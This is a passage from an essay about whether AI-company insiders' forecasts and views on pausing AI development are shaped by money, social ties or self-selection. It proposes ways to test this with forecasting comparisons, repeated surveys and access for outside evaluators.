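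Giving up money shows that people are sincere, but they can still be wrong. Friends and colleagues can persuade each other of something false, and this group is small and closely connected. Mills reports that Coxon had never seen Anthropic compromise safety but had sometimes noticed excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pressing ahead. People who expect powerful AI soon are also more likely to apply for jobs at AI companies, so the survey would show a gap even if working there had never changed anyone's mind.

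Forecasts with short deadlines could help distinguish between the explanations. Companies could ask their staff and a panel of outside forecasters the same questions about what models will do within six months. If insiders have better evidence, their forecasts should be more accurate, and outsiders' forecasts should move towards theirs as the evidence comes out. If insiders mostly share a mood, the events they predict will repeatedly fail to happen by the deadline.

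Researchers could look for the effect of money by asking employees the same questions when they join, after a year, and after they have sold their shares. Carlsmith's essay provides a record of one person's views on joining. If new employees kept the same forecasts of what AI will do but became steadily more opposed to a pause by their own company, that would suggest that financial interest had changed their judgement. The evidence would be stronger if people who had turned down similar jobs showed no such shift.

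A company could also show its private evidence to people with no stake in it. Version 3 requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, but Amodei has since promised evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The choice of evaluators matters. METR, for example, now employs Cotra, who spent years at Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky and Carlsmith, so readers would learn little about the evidence from her agreement with them. They would learn much more if Narayanan or Jones saw the same internal data and moved their forecasts forward by ten years.
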